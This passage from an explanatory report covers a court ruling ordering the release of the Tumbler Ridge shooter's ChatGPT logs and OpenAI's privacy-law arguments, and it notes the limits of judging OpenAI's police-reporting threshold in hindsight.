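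The main court ruling so far is about whether chat logs can be kept secret. In September, British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the chat logs in the lawsuits made public, with narrow exceptions such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had relied partly on Canadian privacy law and on the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages (CityNews, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*). Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the act applies to ChatGPT.

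She did not decide whether OpenAI should have called the police. Global News reported that the logs were due for release on 8 December, which should let outsiders compare what Van Rootselaar wrote with the threshold OpenAI applied. But they will already know the outcome of this case, and they will not see the conversations of users who wrote similar things and hurt nobody.
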